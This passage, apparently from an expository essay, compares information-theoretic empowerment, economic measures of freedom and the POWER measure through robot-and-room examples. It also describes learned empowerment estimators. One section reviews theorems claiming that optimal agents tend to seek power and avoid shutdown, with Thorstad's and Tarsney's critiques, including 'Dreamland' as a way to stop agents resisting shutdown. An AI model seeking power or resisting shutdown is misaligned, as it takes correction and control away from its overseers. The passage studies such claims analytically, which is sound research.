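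The ice can be a better place to wait for a later goal than the dead end, even though the dead end has higher empowerment. Suppose the later goal is equally likely to be any of 16 cells, and the robot has two steps to reach it. Thirteen of the cells are around the robot's position on the ice, and the other three are in the corridor, too far from the ice to reach in time. From the ice, the robot reaches a requested nearby cell with probability 0.54, so its average attainment over all 16 goals is 0.44. From the dead end in the corridor, the average is 0.19. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the dead end and do less than half as well, even with all goals equally likely. As with the robot that reached the right room nine times in ten, capacity does not measure how often the robot succeeds.

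Which state has the highest empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. In the example with the trap, Jung and colleagues include another state, where the outcomes of the two actions overlap. For one step, this state has 1.71 effective outcomes and the state next to the trap has 2. For two steps, the figures are 2.17 and 2, so the order is reversed.

A horizon can be too short or too long. With a horizon of one step, a robot in an open field has no more empowerment than one in a tiny room with walls just beyond the next cell. Salge and colleagues consider a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, which is long enough for the robot to reach any cell. Every cell then has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100\approx 6.64$ bits, so the robot can't use empowerment to choose between them, even though it would reach most goals sooner from the middle. They call this problem the "Tragedy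 of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

The choice of sensors matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an otherwise empty grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. Without the box, the robot can reach 61 cells from any starting cell, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

| | Robot senses the box | Robot does not sense the box |
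|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | the same |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box is only an obstacle, so the robot does best to keep away from it. A pushable box adds outcomes, because the robot can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. The robot's empowerment counts each of these combinations only if the robot can sense the box. The robot can do the same number of things to the world in both cells of the bottom row.

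A designer who chooses the sensors therefore also chooses which later goals the agent prepares for. If someone later wants the box moved, a robot that senses it will probably be nearby, while one that doesn't could be anywhere. If no later goal involves the box, the first robot gains nothing from having been drawn to it. The formula has no goal distribution, but the choice of sensors can partly substitute for one. Salge and colleagues suggest using this deliberately, for example by including only a location sensor in the calculation so that an agent concentrates on moving around.

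### Mazes, pendulums and bicycles

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in a 10-by-10 maze. Two-step empowerment ranged from 1.58 to 3.70 bits, the same values given above for the end of the corridor and the open floor. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. They also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest paths from it to all the other cells. Cells with higher empowerment tended to have shorter average paths, but the relationship was only rough.

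Of the early results, this one bears most directly on later goals. A short average path means that the robot can, on average, reach a randomly chosen cell quickly. Empowerment is calculated over only ten steps, yet it gives some indication of how well placed a cell is in the whole maze. According to Salge and colleagues, Anthony and colleagues (2008) found a similar link between empowerment and centrality in the box world and in random networks. The link did not hold when the box was beyond the robot's horizon, and nobody had worked out in general when it holds. The maze experiment also did not include a robot that moved to a good cell and then received a goal. A robot that always steps to the most empowered neighbouring cell can get stuck at a local peak, some way from the best cell in the maze.

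Klyubin and colleagues also describe a case where empowerment and average distance should diverge. If a predator is loose in the maze, average distance does not reflect the danger. Empowerment can, if one assumes that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, which makes its empowerment zero. The agent then has a reason to avoid being eaten, which is good preparation for nearly any goal it might receive.

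Jung and colleagues first illustrate empowerment with a standard test problem, in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Three-step empowerment is higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It is also higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is in the car, near the destination, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere. These are also the places the taxi must visit to complete its task.

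Jung and colleagues then moved from grids to simulated machines with continuous positions and speeds. Without noise, an agent in such a system could in principle tell apart infinitely many outcomes, which makes exact capacity a problem. They therefore added random noise to the simulated outcomes and estimated capacity from samples. At each step, their agents worked out which state each available action would lead to, calculated the empowerment of each state, and greedily took the action that led to the highest.

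The first machine was a pendulum that started out hanging straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Looking three steps ahead, the agent swung it back and forth until it had enough speed, then brought it upright and kept it there, in almost the same way as a controller designed to do this as fast as possible. In the second task, the agent steered a bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. It kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the failures no rider could have prevented the fall. The third machine was an acrobot, a two-part arm that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. Looking five steps ahead, the agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there.

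Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, help to explain why these agents end up balancing things. They assume that the agent can only push weakly, so that the later state depends roughly linearly on its actions. Empowerment, here in natural units rather than bits, is then

$$C=\max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\sigma_i=P}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i).$$

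Each $\rho_i$ measures how strongly one kind of push changes the later state, and $\sigma_i$ is the share of the total power $P$ that the agent puts into it. Empowerment is high where small pushes have large effects, as when a pendulum is upright and a slight push decides which way it falls. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity undoes a slight push. Tiomkin and colleagues used this method to balance single and double pendulums and a pole on a cart, again without a reward.

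The outcome depends on the settings, however. Salge and colleagues found that when they gave the pendulum more power, an agent using a similar formula could let it hang. With little power only the largest $\rho_i$ matters, but a stronger agent can also exploit the smaller ones, which creates a new peak of empowerment at the bottom. Other settings made the pendulum swing back and forth forever. Jung and colleagues also had to choose the horizon, the time step and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error, and they picked the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. For the acrobot, they gave the agent a "balance" action that they had derived from the physics of the handstand. So although the agents received no goal, the designers chose the settings knowing what they hoped to see.

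In a last experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum behaves. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a method that explores systematically and, unlike the empowered agent, receives a reward for the upright position. The empowered agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes. RMAX took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the possible states into a grid, and then performed somewhat better as measured by the reward. The difference in speed is hard to attribute to empowerment alone. The empowered agent learned with a statistical model that generalises from a few observations, while RMAX had to visit each part of its grid and also learn the reward. The empowered agent also received a bonus for actions whose effects it could not yet predict, so part of its exploration came from curiosity.

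### The AI Empowerment Hypothesis

Salge and colleagues stated three hypotheses that motivate work on empowerment. The first two are that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution tends to increase it. The third, the *AI Empowerment Hypothesis*, is that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that doesn't depend on any task but leads to behaviour useful for a range of goals.

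Salge and colleagues introduce the general idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues think people prefer being rich, healthy and free for a similar reason, since all of these leave a person better prepared. Empowerment is meant to measure this preparedness in a way that an agent can calculate from what it knows about its immediate surroundings. For the AI version of the idea, they cite successes such as balancing a pole and finding central places in a maze, and they point out that an empowered agent has a built-in reason not to get stuck.

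They acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to the state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered. They leave open when maximising empowerment helps with a task specified later, and they do not consider any of the three hypotheses proven. They add that the hypotheses may not even be testable in this general form, so researchers would have to apply them to particular tasks.

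Jung and colleagues go further and describe a highly empowered place as the "best guess" for an agent that expects an unknown goal and wants to reach it in as few steps as possible. They compare the agent to a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty kicker and so stands in the middle of the goal. This reasoning relies on the link with centrality, so it also depends on the assumption that all goals are equally likely. If the goalkeeper knew that the kicker nearly always shoots to the left, he would have no reason to stand in the middle.

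The control tasks provide weaker support than they seem to. In each, the researchers had a single goal in mind from the start, and the agent happened to achieve it. Jung and colleagues note that the agent would have failed if the goal had been to hold the pendulum at a slanted angle. They consider such a goal unnatural and describe their tasks as survival problems, in which the agent has to stay away from states where it can no longer do anything. Avoiding those states preserves its options for later, which is an advantage. But none of these experiments gave the agent a new goal once it had balanced the pendulum or the bicycle, so they did not measure how well or how quickly it could then do something else. For some goals, such as leaving the pendulum at rest at the bottom, the upright position would be a poor place to start.

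### Reacting along the way

The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This can badly underestimate what the agent could do for a later goal. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two landings at random, each with a red and a green button. On the first landing, red opens the way to the kitchen and green to the library. On the second, red opens the way to the library and green to the kitchen. If the robot chooses a button before it leaves the lift, it is equally likely to end up in either room whichever button it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If it looks at the landing first, it can always reach the room it wants, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Given the goal "kitchen", its attainment is 0.5 if it chooses in advance and 1 if it looks first.

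*Closed-loop* empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen. Ordinary mutual information doesn't work well here because it is the same in both directions. A robot that pressed red whenever a randomly changing lamp turned red would have high mutual information with the lamp but no influence on it. According to Salge and colleagues, Philippe Capdepuy proposed using *directed information*, which counts only the influence of actions on what follows, and gave an example in which feedback increased empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from this version and uses the same quantity in the opposite direction, from observations to actions, to measure how much an agent's experience shapes its behaviour.

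*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop form in the spirit of work on *process empowerment* by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025). It covers the whole path and not just its last state:

$$\max\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid S_{0:t-1}).$$

The maximum is over all ways of choosing each action in response to the path so far. For the robot in the lift, the first term is 0 because the robot has no control over which landing it reaches. The second is 1 bit because, once the landing is known, the button determines the room. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, since an agent that can react to the path can also follow a fixed sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues expected the two values to differ little in most situations and the closed-loop one to take far more computation.

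On the open floor of the grid, all 25 two-step sequences trace different paths, so counting the whole path raises the value from 3.70 to 4.64 bits, although the robot still reaches only 13 cells. The extra bits are useful only if a later goal may specify a route, not just a destination.

All these versions measure *potential empowerment*, which depends on what the agent could do. *Effective empowerment*, which Matusch and colleagues calculated from recordings, is the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. A robot on the open floor that always makes the same two moves has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits and an effective empowerment of 0. If it picks its moves at random instead, its effective empowerment is 3.54 bits, as in the earlier table.

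An agent that seeks high potential empowerment may have little effective empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent does not follow the action probabilities that achieve capacity. It uses them to evaluate states, then chooses its actions based on those evaluations, so once it has balanced a pendulum, it may do little except keep it upright.

Potential empowerment is the more relevant of the two for a later goal if the agent can work out what to do when the goal arrives, because it will then abandon its old habits. If the agent can only choose among behaviours it has already practised, its success depends on what those behaviours can achieve, and the capacity over all possible action sequences may greatly overstate its prospects.

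## Valuing options with and without a distribution over goals

By the 1960s, long before anyone defined empowerment, economists were asking how to value a set of options before the time comes to choose. Some wanted a measure of freedom that does not depend on what the chooser will want. Others asked how to value options while the chooser's future wants are uncertain. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations the same way as the simplest measure of freedom. A more recent measure called POWER takes the second approach and starts from uncertain wants.

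### Counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compare sets of options by how much freedom they offer the person choosing. They propose three axioms:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
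3. *Independence.* If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ exactly when $A\cup\{x\}$ offers at least as much as $B\cup\{x\}$.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options.

The proof starts with sets of equal size. By the first axiom, all sets of size 1 have equal value. Suppose all sets of size $n$ have equal value, and take two sets $A$ and $B$ of size $n+1$. If they share an option, remove it from both. The remaining sets have size $n$, so they have equal value, and by independence so do $A$ and $B$. If $A$ and $B$ share nothing, replace one option in $A$ with one from $B$. The new set overlaps with both $A$ and $B$, so it has the same value as each of them, and $A$ and $B$ therefore have equal value.

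The set $\{x,y\}$ offers more freedom than $\{x\}$. By independence, this remains true when the same other options are added to both sets, so adding a new option always increases freedom. If $A$ has more options than $B$, then some subset of $A$ has the same size as $B$ and offers the same freedom. Each remaining option in $A$ adds freedom, so $A$ offers more than $B$.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive". Empowerment follows it when actions have deterministic outcomes, because empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, which ranks situations in the same order as the number. A designer who has a robot use empowerment to choose where to wait therefore accepts all three axioms in this case.

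The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that counting leaves out how good the options are. Counting implies that a person choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as a person choosing among three she considers excellent. His objection applies even to the first axiom, which treats a robot locked in the library and a robot locked in a broom cupboard as equally free. Independence is questionable too. A person who can take only the train and a person who can take only a red bus are equally free by the first axiom. If a blue bus becomes available to both, independence implies that they are still equally free, although one can now choose between a train and a bus and the other only between two colours of bus.

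### Adding up over future tastes

If one knows exactly what a person will want, one can value a set of options by its best member. Economists call this rule *indirect utility*, and Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* considers it alongside counting the options and ways of combining the two. Under indirect utility, options other than the best add no value, so there is no reason to keep them open.

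David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), considered people who do not yet know what they will want. For example, someone who books a restaurant a week ahead may prefer one that serves both fish and meat, even though she will eat only one of them. Kreps starts from a person's complete and transitive ranking of menus, where a menu is a set of options to choose from later. He requires that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also requires that if adding some options to a menu brings no improvement, adding them after the menu has grown in other ways brings none either. Every such ranking then has the form

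$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s).$$

Each $s$ is a possible future taste, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of option $x$ to someone with that taste. The maximum is inside the sum because the person learns her taste before she chooses, just as the robot in the hall receives the request before it picks a door. This also partly answers Sen, because an option that is not the best under any taste adds no value to a menu.

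The theorem does not determine the probabilities of the tastes. Suppose one owner of a robot expects a request for the kitchen with probability 0.9 and for the library with probability 0.1, and values every successful errand at 10. Another owner expects the two requests with equal probability but values a kitchen errand at 18 and a library errand at 2. For both owners, access to the kitchen is worth 9, access to the library 1, and access to both 10, so their choices among menus would not reveal that their expectations differ.

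The ranking of menus does not determine the set of tastes either. The counting rule has at least two representations in Kreps's form. In the first, the person will want only one option and consider the rest worthless, and each option is equally likely to be the one wanted. The value of a menu is then proportional to its size. In the second, every ordering of all $N$ options from worst to best is equally likely, and the person values an option at its place in the order divided by $N+1$. A menu of $n$ options is then worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. Both sets of tastes rank menus the same way, but they differ in how much better one menu is than another. Going from two options to four doubles the value in the first and raises it by a fifth in the second.

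Anyone deciding how much to give up for an extra option therefore needs to know which goals are possible, how probable each one is and how much it matters, because a ranking alone is not enough.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include this information in their measure from the start. Several writers had argued that highly intelligent AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, and Turner and colleagues wanted to test this mathematically, so they needed a definition of power. They adopted a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, the POWER of state $s$ is

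$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in $s$ can collect under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The weights on later steps, $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. The expectation averages over the possible reward functions, which must be bounded.

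Suppose that requests for the kitchen and the library are equally likely in the three-room building. With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot in the hall can collect 9 units of discounted reward under either request. Multiplying by $0.1/0.9$ gives a POWER of 1. A robot locked in the kitchen gets 1 if the request is for the kitchen and 0 otherwise, so its POWER is 0.5. The hall's average value was 0.9 earlier, rather than 1, because it included the step that the robot spends in the hall.

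POWER has the same form as Kreps's sum. The tastes are reward functions, and the options are the ways the agent can divide its future among the states. Unlike in Kreps's sum, the designer has to supply the probabilities.

### Two rooms and eight rooms

Suppose a robot can wait on a small landing with two doors or a large landing with eight. Each door leads to a different room and locks behind the robot. Capacity is 1 bit on the small landing and 3 bits on the large one.

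To calculate POWER, suppose the reward of each room is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Once the robot knows the rewards, it enters the best room it can reach and stays there, so POWER is the expected value of the best of $n$ rewards. All $n$ are below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so this expected value is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

POWER is then 0.67 on the small landing and 0.89 on the large one. The ranking is the same as for capacity, but the large landing has three times the capacity and only a third more expected reward. With sixteen doors, capacity would rise to 4 bits and POWER only to 0.94. If instead exactly one of the ten rooms, each equally likely, has a reward of 1, POWER is 0.2 on the small landing and 0.8 on the large one, which is four times as much. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much more reward the agent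 can expect, even when it gives the right order.

Ranking the landings by capacity can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose every request will be for one of the two rooms off the small landing, with equal probability. The small landing now has a POWER of 1 and the large landing 0, but their capacities are still 1 and 3 bits. More generally, if the reward is always in a single room, the small landing is the better place to wait whenever its two rooms account for more than half of all requests.

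The ranking can reverse because the two landings lead to different rooms. If the large landing led to the other landing's two rooms plus six more, it would be at least as good under every distribution over rewards.

### Counterexamples to empowerment

Turner and colleagues also argue that empowerment can misjudge control over the future for reasons unrelated to which goals are likely. One reason is that empowerment covers only a fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot stands at a junction between two dead ends and has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in either dead end, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but after an even number it is always back at the junction, so its empowerment is 0. As the horizon grows, empowerment keeps alternating between these values instead of converging.

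With independent uniform rewards, POWER does converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1, to 7/12 or about 0.58. This is because the robot spends half its time at the junction, where the average reward is 1/2, and half in the better dead end, where it is 2/3.

Another counterexample depends on the intermediate steps. In each of two buildings, a robot chooses between a left and a right corridor and then enters the kitchen or the library, where it stays. In the rigid building, the left corridor leads only to the kitchen and the right one only to the library. In the flexible building, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because from its starting point the robot can reach either of two corridors in one step and either of two rooms in two or more.

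If a later goal rewards both the left corridor and the library, the robot can collect both rewards in the flexible building but only one in the rigid building. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=0.5$, the corridor and the final room have equal weight. The robot can choose the better corridor and the better room separately in the flexible building, but has to choose between two fixed corridor-room pairs in the rigid one.

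| Measure | Rigid building | Flexible building |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity from actions to place, any horizon | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Capacity from policies to whole path | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring capacity from the agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states, for an agent that follows *stationary* policies, which always make the same choice in the same state. The rigid building allows two paths and the flexible one four, so the flexible building now has the higher value. The fix also works at the junction, where a stationary policy always picks the same dead end, so there are two possible paths, or 1 bit, at any horizon.

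As with the whole paths on the open floor, the extra bit is useful only if later goals involve the route. POWER would be the same for both buildings if the distribution over goals gave the corridors no reward. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to the repaired measure because POWER is defined in terms of the best value an agent can obtain.

### When the distribution is unknown

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends heavily on the distribution over goals. For example, if the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, a state of permanent shutdown has the highest possible POWER.

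To reach conclusions that hold more widely, Turner and colleagues consider all the distributions that can be produced from any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ by swapping which states receive which rewards. This set is the *orbit* of $\mathcal{D}$. State $s$ has more POWER than $s'$ for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour $s$ as favour $s'$. They prove that this holds whenever the options at $s$ contain a copy of the options at $s'$. This means that swapping pairs of states turns every option at $s'$ that could be the best for some goal into one available at $s$.

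The two landings satisfy this condition. Suppose a corridor leads to both of them, so that the building has 13 states: the corridor, the two landings and the ten rooms. Under the distribution that reversed the ranking, only one state has a reward, and it is equally likely to be either of two particular states. There are 78 ways to choose those two states. The large landing has more POWER in 52 of them, the landings are equal in 19, and the small landing has more in 7, including the one that reversed the ranking.

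These numbers are useful to someone who considers all 78 distributions equally plausible, but not to someone who knows which one is right. Turner and colleagues similarly note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

The condition is also strict. If the doors on the large landing sent the robot to the wrong room once in a hundred attempts, the options there would no longer contain an exact copy of those on the small landing. The theorem would then not apply, although the large landing would still be better for nearly all goals. Turner and colleagues prove results under a weaker condition for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. This condition compares only the patterns of states that the agent can settle into. They conclude that most reward functions lead such an agent to avoid any single state it could never leave, including being shut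 down or losing at Pac-Man. These results still cover only agents with optimal policies in finite environments that they can observe completely.

Turner and colleagues also show that an agent with a known goal does not always move towards POWER. In their example, one state has a POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet with independent uniform rewards the better move is towards the state with less POWER in two cases out of three. The same numbers apply to a robot in a small building where a junction leads to a lounge and to a landing with two final rooms. The robot can stay in the lounge or go on to the landing, but it can't stay on the landing. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a robot in the lounge can choose the best of three places to stay, and a robot on the landing the best of two, so the lounge has more POWER. A robot at the junction that knows the rewards enters the lounge only if the lounge is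 the best of the three, and otherwise goes straight to the landing.

A robot that must wait overnight without knowing the rewards should still choose the lounge. POWER measures how well it can expect to do from each location once it is given a goal. For goals specified later, this matters more than what agents do when they already have one.

POWER also assumes that an agent will pursue its goal optimally once it receives it. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some ticket would win, but it seems wrong to conclude that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find. Suppose one place leads to two final states that are both easy to find, and a second leads to three, two of which require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With independent uniform rewards, the second place has a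 POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the first. But an agent that can find only the easy state gets 0.5 on average from the second place, so the first is better for it.

### How the designer describes the states

Even with independent uniform rewards, POWER depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose the broom cupboard contains a dial that the robot can turn to any of eight positions. A robot locked inside has a POWER of 0.5 if the designer's description leaves out the dial, but 0.89 if each position is a separate state with its own reward. The second figure is higher than the robot's POWER in the hall, where it could choose between the kitchen and the library.

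In the extreme case, the description includes a complete log of the robot's actions, so the robot never visits the same state twice. If the robot always has the same number of actions and the rewards are independent, every state has the same POWER, even one where the robot is locked in a box and can affect nothing outside it. An unlimited log requires infinitely many states, which the setting of Turner and colleagues doesn't allow, but a detailed record of the past could have much the same effect.

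Keeping the original distribution, in which the reward depends on the room and not on the log, avoids this result and leaves POWER unchanged. But that choice involves a judgement about which differences will matter for future goals. Choosing the sensors for empowerment involves the same judgement.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, bases an objection on this dependence. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. All the agent does there is something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

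Thorstad thinks this leaves two unattractive replies. One is that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, because they hardly differ. But then we can predict little about what an agent will do by counting states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support. The other is that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, in which case offering it to them would be an easy way to stop them from resisting shutdown.

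### What the theorems leave open

Dreamland belongs to a broader critique. Thorstad's target is the use of such theorems to argue that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he raises five challenges:

- *Premise shifting.* The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank.
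- *The wise fool problem.* The argument requires agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but it models them with simple reinforcement learning, which does not fully capture even human thinking.
- *Designer neutrality.* The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the rewards.
- *Threat durability.* Some of the dangers in the models may have simple technical fixes, such as Dreamland.
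- *Amorality.* The agents in the models have no moral understanding or motivation. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to harm her.

Designer neutrality matters most for later goals. Thorstad points out that an agent with its own probabilities over reward functions will maximise expected reward under those probabilities, and that rearranged versions of them don't affect what it does. A robot whose owner asks for the kitchen on nine mornings in ten should prepare for the kitchen, even though other owners, with the requests rearranged, would have wanted something else.

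This counts against using results about "most" distributions in place of the right one, but not against POWER as a measure, because POWER with the right distribution gives the right answer for this robot. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Rankings that need no distribution

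Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far one can rank situations by power while knowing almost nothing about the agent's goals. He describes each situation by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about. His agents maximise expected utility, and he draws their goals at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no goals and makes complete indifference infinitely unlikely.

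In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more. Whatever its goal, an agent can do at least as well in the first situation, so a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, staying alive and gathering free information both fit this pattern. An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and so bring about what would have happened without it, and an informed agent can always ignore what it has learned.

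Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. The alcove guarantees the kitchen and rules out the library, while the hall with worn wheels offers each with a probability of at most 0.6, so neither set of possibilities includes the other. Tarsney therefore also allows relabelling, where a set counts as larger if it contains the other set with its outcomes swapped. If a situation offers more in this looser sense, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, and strictly more likely if the larger set extends the relabelled one in every direction. But relabelling doesn't settle the choice between the alcove and the hall either.

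Tarsney then proves that any ranking that compares every pair of situations will sometimes be wrong about which one a random agent is more likely to prefer, unless we know more about how the agent's goals arise. His proof uses two situations, which we can picture as lifts in a building with ten rooms. A robot has to wait in one of the lifts until it learns which rooms are good. In the *veto lift*, the robot names one room, and the lift takes it to one of the other nine at random. The *request lift* takes the robot to the room it names with probability 3/12 and to each of the others with probability 1/12.

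| What the robot learns later | Veto lift | Request lift |
|---|---|---|
| One room is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One room is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.55 | 0.57 |

All three distributions treat the ten rooms alike. The veto lift is better if nearly every room satisfies the goal, because the robot only has to avoid the bad one, while the request lift is better if only one room does. The first two distributions rule out too many goals to meet Tarsney's conditions, but distributions that do meet them can be arbitrarily close to these two.

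In the example with two landings, the ranking reversed because some rooms were more likely to be requested than others. A designer who knows nothing about later goals might reasonably treat all rooms alike, but ranking the lifts also requires knowing whether those goals will be easy or hard to satisfy. With independent uniform rewards, the request lift is slightly better, but that result depends on an assumption about how rewards vary. The veto lift has the higher capacity, 0.15 bits against 0.13, whatever the goals are like.

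Tarsney's exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A robot with a master key that takes it to whichever of the ten rooms it chooses does at least as well as a robot with either lift in every row of the table. It also has the highest possible capacity, 3.32 bits. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, so Tarsney expects his results to predict most about agents with a realistic chance of almost complete control, and relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have to compromise and seeking power means giving up other things.

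## Learned empowerment as preparation for later tasks

One can calculate empowerment exactly in grid worlds and small buildings because they have few enough states to list. The exact calculation doesn't work for a robot with a camera or an agent in a game like Crafter. It uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which needs the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, and nobody has these probabilities for a real robot. There are also too many sequences. Crafter has 17 actions, so there are about 1.4 million sequences of only five steps. An agent that seeks empowerment also needs to know the empowerment of every state it might move to, so it would have to repeat the whole calculation constantly.

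Researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience. An agent that follows such an estimate can be badly prepared for a later goal, either because the estimate is wrong or because empowerment, even when estimated accurately, may be a poor guide to that goal.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende begin by splitting the mutual information between an action sequence $A$ and the final state $S'$, from a starting state $s$, into two parts:

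$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

The first part is easy to obtain because the agent chooses its own actions. The second is the uncertainty about what the agent did that remains for someone who sees only where it started and where it ended up. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability $p(a\mid s',s)$ of each sequence given the outcome. Mohamed and Rezende replace this with a guess $q(a\mid s',s)$ from a neural network called the *decoder*. The resulting error is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the guess can only make the mutual information look smaller:

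$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

This is a *variational lower bound*, and it is exact when the decoder's probabilities are correct. The robot with two actions that each lead to the intended room with probability 0.9 has an empowerment of 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns "left" a probability of 0.9 when the robot is in the kitchen produces exactly this value. An overconfident decoder that assigns 0.99 produces 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns 0.5 produces 0.

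The method alternates between two steps. It trains the decoder on past experience to predict the action sequence from the first and last states. It then changes how often the agent considers each sequence, in favour of those the decoder can identify:

$$\omega(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s,s')]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours them, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The estimate of empowerment is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(s)$, which another network learns to produce directly from the state. The agent never needs the transition probabilities, because it averages over outcomes it has experienced.

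A lower bound can still rank states wrongly if it is tighter for some states than for others. Suppose another spot in the building offers only 0.4 bits, but the decoder is perfect there. With the overconfident decoder, the two doors would seem to offer 0.32 bits, so the robot would wait at the other spot even though its empowerment is higher at the doors.

Mohamed and Rezende report that agents using their method behaved like agents using the exact calculation wherever they could compare the two, and they then trained agents from images. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tried the method on a pendulum and on a ball in a box with hard walls. Empowerment should peak when the pendulum is upright and when the ball is in the centre, but the method found neither peak. This is weak evidence against the method, because Ji and colleagues had to write their own implementation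 and show only one training run for each problem.

### Filling the strongest channels first

LatentGCE, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, did find the peaks on the same two problems. It avoids the decoder by predicting forwards, from actions to outcomes. Neural networks turn the state and the action sequence into short lists of numbers, and the method learns a model in which the outcome numbers depend linearly on the action numbers, with some Gaussian noise. The capacity of such a channel has an exact formula when the total power of the inputs is limited. Tiomkin and colleagues used the same formula for an agent that can only push weakly, but in LatentGCE the networks learn a description of the world in which the formula applies.

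The best way to divide the power $P$ is known as *water-filling*. If $\rho_i$ is the strength of channel $i$, the power it receives is

$$\sigma_i=\max\Big(0,\;\nu-\frac{1}{\rho_i}\Big),$$

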